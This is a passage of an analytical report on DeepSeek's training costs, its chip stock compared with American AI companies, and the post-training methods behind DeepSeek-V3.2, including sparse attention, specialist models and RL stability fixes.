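The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had shares of 22.6 and 12.3 per cent, as noted in the first section. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of a video model, Hailuo 02, to which Denain and Wu attribute about 40 per cent of the company's final-run compute. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, which is somewhat too low because Denain and Wu couldn't remove video research from the total.

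Final training runs may since have become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's compute budget kept growing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate, though much of that will go to serving users.

If final runs made up between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of DeepSeek's research compute too, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply a total of $26 million to $61 million. Lambert's ratio for pretraining gives $17 million to $28 million for V3 alone. DeepSeek could skip some experiments that American laboratories had already run, which favours the lower figures. But it also developed much of V3's design itself, and had to run its own tests of those parts. The top of the range, $61 million, would buy 30 million GPU-hours, which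 would take the V3 cluster 20 months, so DeepSeek would have needed other chips.

### Comparing final runs with final runs

The $5.6 million covers one final training run, so we should compare it only with the cost of other models' final runs. The table's figures are based on a price of $2 per GPU-hour and the assumption that GPT-4o's chips ran as fast as V3's.

| Model | Evidence | Cost of final run | Multiple of V3 |
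|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2.8 million GPU-hours, from DeepSeek | $5.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated by Epoch AI | $16–81 million | 3–15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | "a few $10M's", from Anthropic's chief executive | $20–50 million | 4–9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million GPU-hours, from Meta | $62 million | 11 |

The figure for Claude comes from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* by Amodei, who runs a competitor of DeepSeek. He declined to give an exact number, so the range in the table is only an interpretation of his phrase. He accepted the $6 million at face value but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for that sum what cost American companies billions. He added that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, when reaching a given level of performance took more compute.

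V3's final run was therefore about 3 to 15 times cheaper than those of the models it rivalled. This is a large saving, but comparisons that mix categories of spending make it look much larger. For example, dividing OpenAI's $5 billion for research and development by the cost of V3's final run gives a ratio of about 900.

An even worse comparison uses R1's smaller figure, $294,000. In September 2025, a Reuters report carried by CTV News set it beside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. That makes R1 look at least 340 times cheaper, but its figure covers only post-training, while Altman's included pretraining. Adding V3's cost reduces the ratio to 17. Even this is doubtful, because Altman was speaking in 2023 about older models and didn't specify whether he meant a single run.

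### Whether DeepSeek misled anyone

In DeepSeek's defence, it gave the GPU-hours and their assumed price in the same paragraph of the V3 report as the dollar figure, and stated there that the figure excluded research. Meta had published GPU-hours for Llama in the same way, so Willison could compare the two fairly. DeepSeek never gave $5.6 million as the cost of R1. Lambert called it "deceptive" to price a model by its final run alone, but he later explained in a note added to his Interconnects article that he mostly meant the public's reaction, since DeepSeek had stated the limits of its figure.

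DeepSeek later disclosed that its R1 run used 512 chips, a quarter of the number it had already reported for V3. This disproved SemiAnalysis's January 2025 argument that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of the paper because it would show that the company had more chips than people believed.

But DeepSeek presented V3's cost in a way that encouraged the misreading. The report's abstract gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning that the figure excludes anything, and the introduction puts the total at "only" $5.576 million. Where the report does state what is excluded, it lists research and experiments but not staff or the R1-series teacher. DeepSeek also gave no indication of how large the omitted costs were, so readers couldn't tell whether the full cost was twice the published figure or a hundred times as much. Lambert noted that a Chinese company under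 export controls has an obvious reason to stress how much it can do with little.

Other companies have handled this differently. In November 2025, when reports put the training cost of Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, the chief executive of its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, wouldn't endorse the number, saying that research and experiments are a major part of the cost (Lv 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further and includes the allocation of the company's compute among the measures it proposes to make public.

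The $5.6 million figure for V3 seems easier to defend than the $294,000 figure for R1, because a careful reader had everything needed to interpret it correctly. The passage that gives R1's cost doesn't mention V3's pretraining, and DeepSeek published it eight months after the crash, when it had every reason to know how people would read such a figure.

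## How many chips DeepSeek held, and how many the leaders held

DeepSeek never published its total chip stock. Estimates for early 2025 run from a few thousand H100-equivalents to 50,000, and the quality of the evidence behind them varies widely. The raw compute ratio between DeepSeek and its American rivals would therefore be uncertain by about the same factor even if we knew exactly how many chips the rivals had.

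### What DeepSeek and High-Flyer said they had

The best evidence is DeepSeek's own account of its training runs, because the GPU-hours can be checked against the size of the models. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1. The 512 may have been part of V3's cluster, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice. On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek said that serving V3 and R1 to customers took up to 278 servers with eight H800s each, or 2,224 chips. It moved servers between customer use and research as demand changed, so these chips may also overlap with those used for training. We can safely conclude only that DeepSeek had at least 2,200 H800s.

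High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, also had older chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in May 2023 that High-Flyer had acquired 10,000 A100s before the US restricted them, according to the biography *Liang Wenfeng*. SemiAnalysis dates the purchase to 2021. DeepSeek first acknowledged owning A100s in September 2025, in the supplement to its Nature paper, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. There is little reason to doubt the purchase, since it was legal and Liang announced it before DeepSeek was famous. But the chips were about four years old by the time of R1, and High-Flyer also needed chips for trading.

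At 0.315 of an H100 each, 10,000 A100s are worth 3,150 H100-equivalents. Adding V3's cluster gives about 5,200, which is a reasonable low estimate.

### SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hoppers

SemiAnalysis published the best-known higher estimate on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out. It believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hoppers, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, H800 and H20. It thought about 10,000 of these were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, which leaves about 30,000 H20s. It put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

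SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "orders for many more H20's", so at least some of the 30,000 H20s in the 50,000-chip estimate had apparently not arrived. The $1.6 billion seems to include them. That is $32,000 per chip for 50,000 Hoppers, which is plausible with servers included, but $80,000 per chip for the 20,000 H800s and H100s alone. The estimate may therefore describe what DeepSeek would have once its orders were filled, rather than what it had while training V3 and R1.

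SemiAnalysis also doesn't name its sources. It refers readers to a model of chip supply that it sells, so outsiders can't check its figure of 10,000 H800s. Its founder, Dylan Patel, had said in November 2024 that DeepSeek had over 50,000 Hopper chips, so others who gave that number in January 2025 may have been repeating his estimate rather than confirming it independently.

Even if the count is right, DeepSeek didn't have all these chips for research. SemiAnalysis says that the chips were in several locations and that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared them for trading, serving customers and training. Chips in different locations can run separate experiments but are hard to combine for one large pretraining run. This could explain how DeepSeek might have had 20,000 fast chips and still trained V3 on 2,048. DeepSeek gives a simpler explanation, that regulation kept the cluster small.

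### From 50,000 chips to 24,500 H100-equivalents

A count of Hoppers treats an H20 as equal to an H100. The table below corrects this with the weights from the first section, which are based on 16-bit speeds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares 8-bit speeds, which give the same weights for these chips.

| Chip | Number | Weight | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
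| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | | 24,500 |

Including High-Flyer's A100s would raise the total to about 27,700. Without them, the total would be 20,000 if none of the H20s had arrived. The uncertainty about the H20 orders matters much less for pretraining than one would expect from the headline figure, because 30,000 H20s can do less arithmetic than 5,000 H100s.

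It matters more for RL and for serving customers, where the H20's fast memory is more important than its slow arithmetic. Measured by memory speed, 50,000 Hoppers are worth about 50,000 H100s, and the H800s and H100s make up 40 per cent of the stock, down from over 80 per cent when measured by arithmetic speed. The arithmetic count is better for comparing final runs, which were mostly pretraining.

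### Chips the export rules should have kept out

The 10,000 H100s are the most disputed part of the estimate. Nvidia had barely begun shipping H100s when the US restricted their sale to China in October 2022. If DeepSeek had 10,000 of them in China, nearly all must have arrived after the restriction.

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s that it couldn't talk about because of the export rules. He offered no evidence. Fortune (2025) reported the allegation, and Elon Musk appeared to agree with it. SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hoppers, pointed out that this was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". Wang's figure is double SemiAnalysis's estimate when both are measured in H100-equivalents, and it looks like a garbled version of that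 estimate.

US officials made a more serious allegation in June 2025. They told Reuters, in a report carried by CTV News, that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s procured after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied in the same report that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Neither account is conclusive, because the officials gave no number and no public evidence, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in showing that its chips reach only permitted buyers.

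Removing the H100s would cut SemiAnalysis's count by a fifth, to 40,000 chips, but its total in H100-equivalents by two-fifths, to 14,500. The estimate of DeepSeek's available computing power therefore depends heavily on whether the allegations are true. The GPU-hours for V3 don't, because DeepSeek attributes them entirely to H800s.

### A lower figure from DeepSeek's founder

In July 2026, a transcript of remarks Liang had made to investors two months earlier spread online. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H-series chips, and that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two.

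If "most" means more than half, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, a year after SemiAnalysis had credited it with 24,500. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because removing the disputed H100s from the SemiAnalysis figure still leaves 14,500, and we have to remove the H20s as well to reach 10,000.

The transcript is probably genuine, though any single number in it could be a transcription error. 虎嗅网, which published it in full in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text, that AI had then tidied it, and that the numbers might be wrong. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed it when Zhang reported the same figures in English in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. But 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, found an institutional investor in DeepSeek that vouched for the content.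 Days after the remarks went viral, DeepSeek also told prospective investors that it was suspending its next funding round (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*), which would be an odd reaction to a forgery.

Liang may also have had reasons to give a low number. He was explaining to investors why DeepSeek needed their money for chips, and he was unlikely to list any it wasn't supposed to have. He may have counted only DeepSeek's chips and not High-Flyer's, or left out the old A100s. If he is right that DeepSeek built all its clusters itself, as 李 and 温 quote him saying, then he did not leave out a large rented cluster.

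A fair estimate is therefore that DeepSeek had about 5,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025. Liang's remarks make the lower half of that range more likely than it seemed at the time, since he was in a position to know and SemiAnalysis was estimating from outside.

### How much of a year's computing V3 and R1 used

V3 and R1 together took 2.935 million GPU-hours. A chip running all year supplies 8,760 GPU-hours, so we can calculate the share of DeepSeek's annual capacity that the two models used for each assumed number of chips.

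| Assumed stock | H100-equivalents | GPU-hours in a year | Share used by V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's cluster alone | 2,048 | 17.9 million | 16% |
| V3's cluster and 10,000 A100s | 5,200 | 45.6 million | 6.4% |
| The upper limit implied by Liang's remarks | 10,000 | 87.6 million | 3.4% |
| SemiAnalysis | 24,500 | 215 million | 1.4% |
| Wang | 50,000 | 438 million | 0.7% |

These shares assume that every chip was always busy and that the stock stayed the same all year. If the chips were idle 30 per cent of the time, each share would be about 1.4 times as large.

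At the companies in the last section, final runs took 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of research and development compute. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, similarly suggests that a final run may be a fifth or less of a whole programme. If the final runs of V3 and R1 took the same share as those companies' runs, the research behind the two models would have kept about 1,500 to 3,500 H800s busy for a year, which is close to what DeepSeek disclosed.

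If SemiAnalysis was right, at least 85 per cent of the capacity went to something else, or the chips arrived too late to use. Either is possible. DeepSeek had other models to develop and customers to serve, and High-Flyer had a trading business. But nothing we know about V3 and R1 requires a stock of 24,500 H100-equivalents, and people who infer a large hidden stock from the quality of the models are assuming what they want to prove.

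### The leaders' chips when R1 came out

The figures for the American companies are also estimates, and they measure slightly different things. Google's and Meta's figures cover the whole company, including chips used to rank advertisements and, at Google, chips rented to other companies. OpenAI rented most of its compute, so its figure has to be estimated from its spending.

| Company | H100-equivalents | Who estimated it | Ratio if DeepSeek had 24,500 | Ratio if DeepSeek had 10,000 |
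|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | over 1 million | Epoch AI, October 2024 | over 40 | over 100 |
| Meta | about 600,000 | Mark Zuckerberg's plan for the end of 2024 | 24 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 190,000–380,000 | Converted from Epoch AI's spending estimate for 2024 | 8–16 | 19–38 |
| xAI | 100,000–200,000 | xAI's announcements about its Colossus cluster | 4–8 | 10–20 |
| Anthropic | 100,000–150,000 | Implied by Dario Amodei's guess about major US AI companies | 4–6 | 10–15 |

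The figure in the OpenAI row is $5 billion of research and development compute spending divided by the cost of renting one H100 for a year at $1.50 to $3 an hour. It excludes the chips that served ChatGPT's users. It is also an average for 2024, and OpenAI's capacity was growing, so the company had more chips by January 2025.

Anthropic hadn't published how many chips it held, so its row in the table is the weakest. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hoppers were within a factor of two or three of what the major US AI companies had, though he cautioned that the report might not be true. His comparison counted each H20 as a whole chip. If the H20s are weighted by arithmetic speed, the factor becomes four to six.

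The comparisons with OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic are the most useful because these companies, like DeepSeek, mainly built models. If SemiAnalysis was right, they had roughly 4 to 16 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had only 10,000 H100-equivalents, they had 10 to 38 times as much, and if it had 5,200, nearly twice that.

We compare final training runs at the second level of the raw compute ratio. V3's final run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1's reinforcement learning added too little to change that figure.

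| Model | Company | FLOP | Basis | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.2–3.1 × 10²⁵ | Converted from Amodei's "a few $10M's" | 4–9 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 3–15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta | 12 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 15 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 1.1–4.9 × 10²⁶ | Converted from Epoch AI's estimate of chips and days | 30–150 |
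| Grok 3 | xAI | 3–5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | 90–150 |

Both conversions assume that the chips ran at V3's speed, and the Claude conversion also assumes $2 per GPU-hour. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the compute used for o1, the model R1 came closest to, so the table has no row for it.

The last two models in the table, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, used far more compute than the others. xAI and OpenAI released them in February 2025, within six weeks of R1, so the companies must have done most of the training before R1 came out. The models that V3 rivalled had used about 3 to 15 times its compute, but the leaders were already running training runs 30 to 150 times as large as V3's. A reader could argue from the first four rows that DeepSeek had nearly caught up, or from the last two that it was far behind.

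If SemiAnalysis was right about how many chips DeepSeek held, OpenAI and xAI also led DeepSeek by a far larger ratio in the FLOP used for their biggest runs than in the number of chips they held. Those two companies put a large part of their chips into one run for months, while DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for less than two months.

### The ratio in late 2026

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fivefold between R1's release and Liang's remarks to investors in May 2026. If DeepSeek started with 24,500 H100-equivalents, it needed about 120,000 by May 2026 to keep its share of the world total, but Liang said it had 20,000.

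Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek also had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips. Cunningham found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for generating text. For raw arithmetic, he puts the ratio between 4.5 and 5.1 to one for Huawei's 950 series, the chips Liang mentioned. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, count a B200 or B300 as about 2.5 H100s. At Cunningham's ratios for raw arithmetic, the allocation is therefore worth roughly 8,000 to 9,000 H100-equivalents. Liang expected Huawei's 950 systems in the second half of the year, so the allocation is probably in addition to the 20,000.

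A far larger purchase may follow. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By the same conversion, that is about 78,000 to 89,000 H100-equivalents, or four times the total Liang said DeepSeek had in May.

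This would put DeepSeek's cluster level with one of the largest AI data centres in China today. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the rooftop cooling equipment could remove, and from that how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were running there by November 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 for each 910C, the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

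The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, owns it. The ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 31 given the uncertainty about Horinger, even if the estimate for Colossus 2 is exact. The comparison indicates the size of the best sites that a Chinese laboratory could hope to rent or copy. It doesn't measure DeepSeek's own position, because Horinger belongs to Huawei and probably serves many customers.

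| Site or company | H100-equivalents | Multiple of DeepSeek's stock in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, by Liang's account | 20,000 | 1 |
| DeepSeek's planned cluster | 78,000–89,000 | 4 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 4 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 57 |
| OpenAI in 2026 | 1.9–3.8 million | 95–190 |

We calculated the OpenAI row by converting the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, again at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. Unlike OpenAI's 2024 figure, this one includes compute for serving users. Even if half of it goes to serving users, the rest is about 50 to 95 times DeepSeek's whole stock, well above the ratio of 8 to 38 at the time of R1.

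Liang described a smaller gap, saying DeepSeek had done its work with a twentieth of the compute used in the US. That would give a leader about 400,000 H100-equivalents, but Colossus 2 alone has nearly three times that. In the version of his remarks that 凤凰网科技 published, however, he also said DeepSeek was two years behind, though he had just given several shorter estimates. OpenAI's compute for 2024 works out to 190,000 to 380,000 H100-equivalents, so a twentieth may be about right if the comparison is with the compute the leaders had when they reached DeepSeek's 2026 level.

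He said the largest models have around 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. Training one, he said, would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s, not counting chips for research. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford that even if it spent all 50 billion yuan from its new funding round, which Zhang puts at about $7.4 billion.

We can roughly check this claim against Horinger, which cost $6.4 billion according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 200,000 Huawei 950s would cost $7.7 billion to $8.8 billion, slightly more than DeepSeek raised. The planned 160,000 would cost $6.2 billion to $7.0 billion, nearly all the money it raised. These estimates are probably high, since newer chips may cost less for the same speed, but they are close enough to make Liang's remark believable.

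Supply is a limit as well as money, because Huawei can't yet make enough chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs to all its customers by the end of March 2026. Together, these chips have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, which is less than that of Colossus 2.

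Peak speed also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in training. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does about eight to ten times as much training work as a 950DT, after accounting for slower communication and failures. By that estimate, DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips would do the work of 16,000 to 20,000 GB300s in a large pretraining run, less than half the 50,000 that Liang said the largest models require.

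## DeepSeek-V3.2: a larger share for post-training

DeepSeek did not pretrain a new base model in 2025. V3.2, released on 1 December, descends from the V3 base of a year earlier, with a new attention method and much more post-training. DeepSeek explained this choice in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It thought closed models were pulling away from open ones (those whose weights anyone can download), and it blamed three weaknesses of open models:

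- Most used standard attention, which is slow on long texts.
- Their developers put too little compute into post-training.
- They made poor agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a search engine.

Later evidence supports the claim that the gap was widening. *How far behind are open models* measured how many months open models took to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks. The delay was shortest around R1's release, when R1 matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had set 4.3 months earlier. By 2026 the delay had grown to 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. R1's timing helped, because laboratories hadn't yet scaled up reasoning models. *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* called it "the perfect time for a fast follow".

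The claim about post-training compute is harder to check, because DeepSeek gave no figures for other laboratories.

### What 10 per cent comes to

DeepSeek's post-training compute budget for V3.2 exceeded 10 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. If the pretraining figure is V3's 2,664,000 GPU-hours, the post-training budget was over 266,000 GPU-hours.

| Model | Post-training GPU-hours | Relative to V3's pretraining |
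|---|---|---|
| V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| V3.2 | over 266,000 | over 10% |

The minimum is 1.8 times the compute R1 took. It would cost about $533,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and V3's cluster could supply it in five and a half days.

DeepSeek didn't specify whether the pretraining cost includes the training it later added to V3's base. For V3.1, it redid the context extension, which it described as "continued pretraining", with 630 billion tokens in the 32,000-token phase and 209 billion in the 128,000-token phase. V3.2 then needed another 944 billion tokens to adapt the model to its new attention method.

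At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the 944 billion tokens would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, more than the total in R1's cost table. This is a lower bound because the passages were 128,000 tokens long, compared with about 4,000 in V3's pretraining. V3.1's tokens would take at least 151,000 GPU-hours at the same rate, and probably took closer to 620,000, judging by how slowly V3's context extension ran. Including both stages raises the base to between 3.0 and 3.5 million GPU-hours, and a tenth of the base to between 298,000 and 345,000.

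The unit matters far more. If DeepSeek meant 10 per cent of the FLOP, and its chips ran as slowly as they did for R1-Zero, post-training would have taken over 3 million GPU-hours, more than pretraining. DeepSeek probably meant GPU-hours, since it wrote of "cost" and had stated V3's costs in GPU-hours and dollars. It also applied the 10 per cent to post-training in one passage and to RL alone in another, without saying whether either included the specialist models described below.

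### Sparse attention as a saving for RL

In standard attention, each new token is compared with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) compares it with at most 2,048 of them. A small component called the lightning indexer chooses which, by giving each earlier token a score:

score = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · k)

Here k is a short list of numbers describing the earlier token, and qⱼ describes the kind of earlier token that indexer head j should match to the new one. Their product measures how well the two match, and wⱼ is the head's weight. Suppose two heads have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An earlier token with matches of 2 and −1 scores 1.2, because the negative match counts as zero, and one with matches of 1 and 1 scores 1.0. If only one of the 2,048 places is left, the first token gets it.

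DeepSeek added DSA to a finished model in two steps. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the model's full attention. Then it switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on the 944 billion tokens.

The saving depends on the length of the answer. The table counts the comparisons one attention head makes in one layer while the model writes an answer. The count leaves out the question.

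| Answer length | Standard attention | DSA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,355 tokens (average in R1's SFT data) | 14 million | 9 million | 1.6 times |
| 16,000 (V3.2 on AIME 2025) | 128 million | 31 million | 4 times |
| 77,000 (V3.2-Speciale on Codeforces) | 2,965 million | 156 million | 19 times |

The total saving is smaller because the indexer still scores every earlier token and the rest of the model works as before. But the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit arithmetic, so each comparison takes little compute.

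DSA also reduces the amount of data read from memory, and this amount limits the speed of generation. V3 stores 70 kilobytes for each earlier token. By token 77,000, standard attention reads about 5.4 gigabytes to produce the next token, while DSA reads 0.14 gigabytes plus the indexer's small entries. Generating many answers in parallel doesn't remove these reads, because the answers can share the model's parameters but not their stored tokens.

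DSA speeds up the longest answers most, and waiting for those answers left chips idle in R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek used DSA throughout V3.2's post-training, so each GPU-hour of RL should have produced more text, but it published no figure for the speed-up. If DSA halved the time per answer, 266,000 GPU-hours of RL would produce as much text as 533,000 without it. That saving would exceed the minimum of 170,000 GPU-hours used to adapt the model. DSA also makes the model cheaper to serve.

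DSA doesn't seem to have made the model worse. DeepSeek gave V3.2-Exp, the experimental version from September, the same post-training as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. The two had similar benchmark scores and similar ratings on ChatbotArena, where people compare models' answers. On AA-LCR, an outside test of long documents, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher. But it had also trained on 944 billion more tokens, which could have hidden a small decline from DSA. Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, thinks DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp early so that others could prepare the custom code DSA needs.

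### Six specialists and one merged RL stage

DeepSeek spent much of the larger budget on models it never released. Starting from the same V3.2 base, it trained a separate specialist in each of six fields:

- mathematics
- programming
- general logical reasoning
- general agent tasks
- coding as an agent
- searching as an agent

Each specialist went through large-scale RL and then generated training examples in its field. DeepSeek trained the final model on these, along with examples of writing and general question answering. V3.2-Exp had used five specialists, according to *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, and V3.2 added one for general agent tasks.

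The method extends the one DeepSeek used for V3, in which it trained specialists for only hundreds of RL steps. DeepSeek found that a model trained on the specialists' examples performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further RL closed the gap. If the minimum budget were split evenly among six specialists and the final model, each would get about 38,000 GPU-hours, close to the 41,000 used for R1's run. V3.2's post-training may therefore have been more like seven runs of R1's size than a single very long run.

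The final RL stage lasted thousands of steps and still used GRPO, though without dividing scores by their standard deviation. It mixed reasoning, agent tasks and general helpfulness from the start, whereas R1's training had begun with reasoning and added general questions later. Training on one skill after another tends to erode the earlier ones, and DeepSeek reported that mixing them avoided this. DeepSeek still used rules to score reasoning and agent tasks for correctness, with a penalty for length. For general questions, a reward model graded each answer against criteria written for that question.

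### Practice tasks for agents

RL on agent tasks needs environments to practise in and an automatic way to check the results. DeepSeek reported over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but most of the prompts don't belong to those environments.

| Type of task | Tasks | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Synthetic |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
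| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| General agent tasks | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

The 1,827 synthetic environments account for only the last row, about 5 per cent of the tasks. To make one, an agent collects data on a subject such as travel, writes tools for querying it, and creates a problem and a program that checks solutions. It then gradually makes the problem harder. In one example, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel. Such a plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check. DeepSeek kept only problems that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, since GRPO can't learn from the rest.

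These few tasks seem to have been useful. V3.2-Exp solved 12 per cent of a sample of 50 at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62 per cent, so the tasks were hard enough to learn from. DeepSeek then ran RL on the synthetic tasks alone, and the model improved on three outside tests of tool use. V3.2-Exp, whose agent training covered only search and code, had not improved on those tests.

The software tasks dealt with an obstacle that had held back R1. DeepSeek collected reported bugs and their fixes from GitHub, and had an agent install each program and run its tests. It kept a case only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and made no passing test fail. On SWE-bench Verified, V3.2 scored 72.1 without long reasoning and 73.1 with it. The May 2025 version of R1 had scored 44.6, but V3.1 reached 66.0 in August, so most of the improvement came before V3.2.

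### Keeping longer RL stable

Small errors that do little harm in a short RL run can build up and ruin a long one. Most of DeepSeek's fixes address one cause of these errors, which is that the model being trained always differs slightly from the model that wrote the answers. They differ because DeepSeek updates the model several times per batch of answers, as it did with R1, and because the software that generates text calculates probabilities slightly differently from the software that trains the model.

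The **unbiased KL estimate** corrects the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1 under both the reference model and the version that wrote the answer, and training has since cut it to 0.001. The reference probability is now 100 times the current one, so the old formula pulls the token back with a strength of 100 − 1 = 99, although the model now hardly ever writes it. The new formula multiplies the penalty by the current probability divided by the one at the time of writing, here 0.01. This reduces the pull to 0.01 × log 100, or about 0.05. DeepSeek also varied the penalty by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, could improve results in mathematics.

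**Off-policy masking.** DeepSeek drops an answer from training if it scored below its group's average and the current model has become much less likely to write it. Good answers are kept regardless of how much the model has changed since generating them. A model learns most from mistakes it would still make, and penalising it for other mistakes can destabilise training.

DeepSeek records which experts the model uses to generate an answer and makes training use the same ones. The router sometimes scores two experts almost equally, so a rounding difference between generation and training can change which one it picks. Training would then adjust experts that had no part in the answer. DeepSeek had fixed the routing this way since V3-0324 and called it crucial.

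In a similar fix, training excludes any very unlikely tokens that the generating software excluded. DeepSeek described the benefits of all four methods but gave no measurements, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

### V3.2 and Speciale against the leaders

DeepSeek also trained V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant, to see what much longer reasoning could achieve. It trained this model only on reasoning data, relaxed the penalty for length, and added an earlier project's data and rewards for mathematical proofs. The table gives DeepSeek's scores, with the average output in thousands of tokens in brackets.

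| Test | GPT-5 (high) | Gemini 3.0 Pro | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.6 (13) | 95.0 (15) | 93.1 (16) | 96.0 (23) |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 88.3 (16) | 97.5 (16) | 92.5 (19) | 99.2 (27) |
| LiveCodeBench | 84.5 (13) | 90.7 (13) | 83.3 (16) | 88.7 (27) |
| Codeforces rating | 2537 (29) | 2708 (22) | 2386 (42) | 2701 (77) |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.7 (8) | 91.9 (8) | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (16) |
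| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 26.3 (15) | 37.7 (15) | 25.1 (21) | 30.6 (35) |

V3.2 was close to GPT-5 on most of these tests but well behind on Codeforces. Speciale matched Gemini's Codeforces rating but used three and a half times as many tokens. On GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which need more knowledge, Speciale used about twice as many tokens as Gemini and still scored six or seven points lower.

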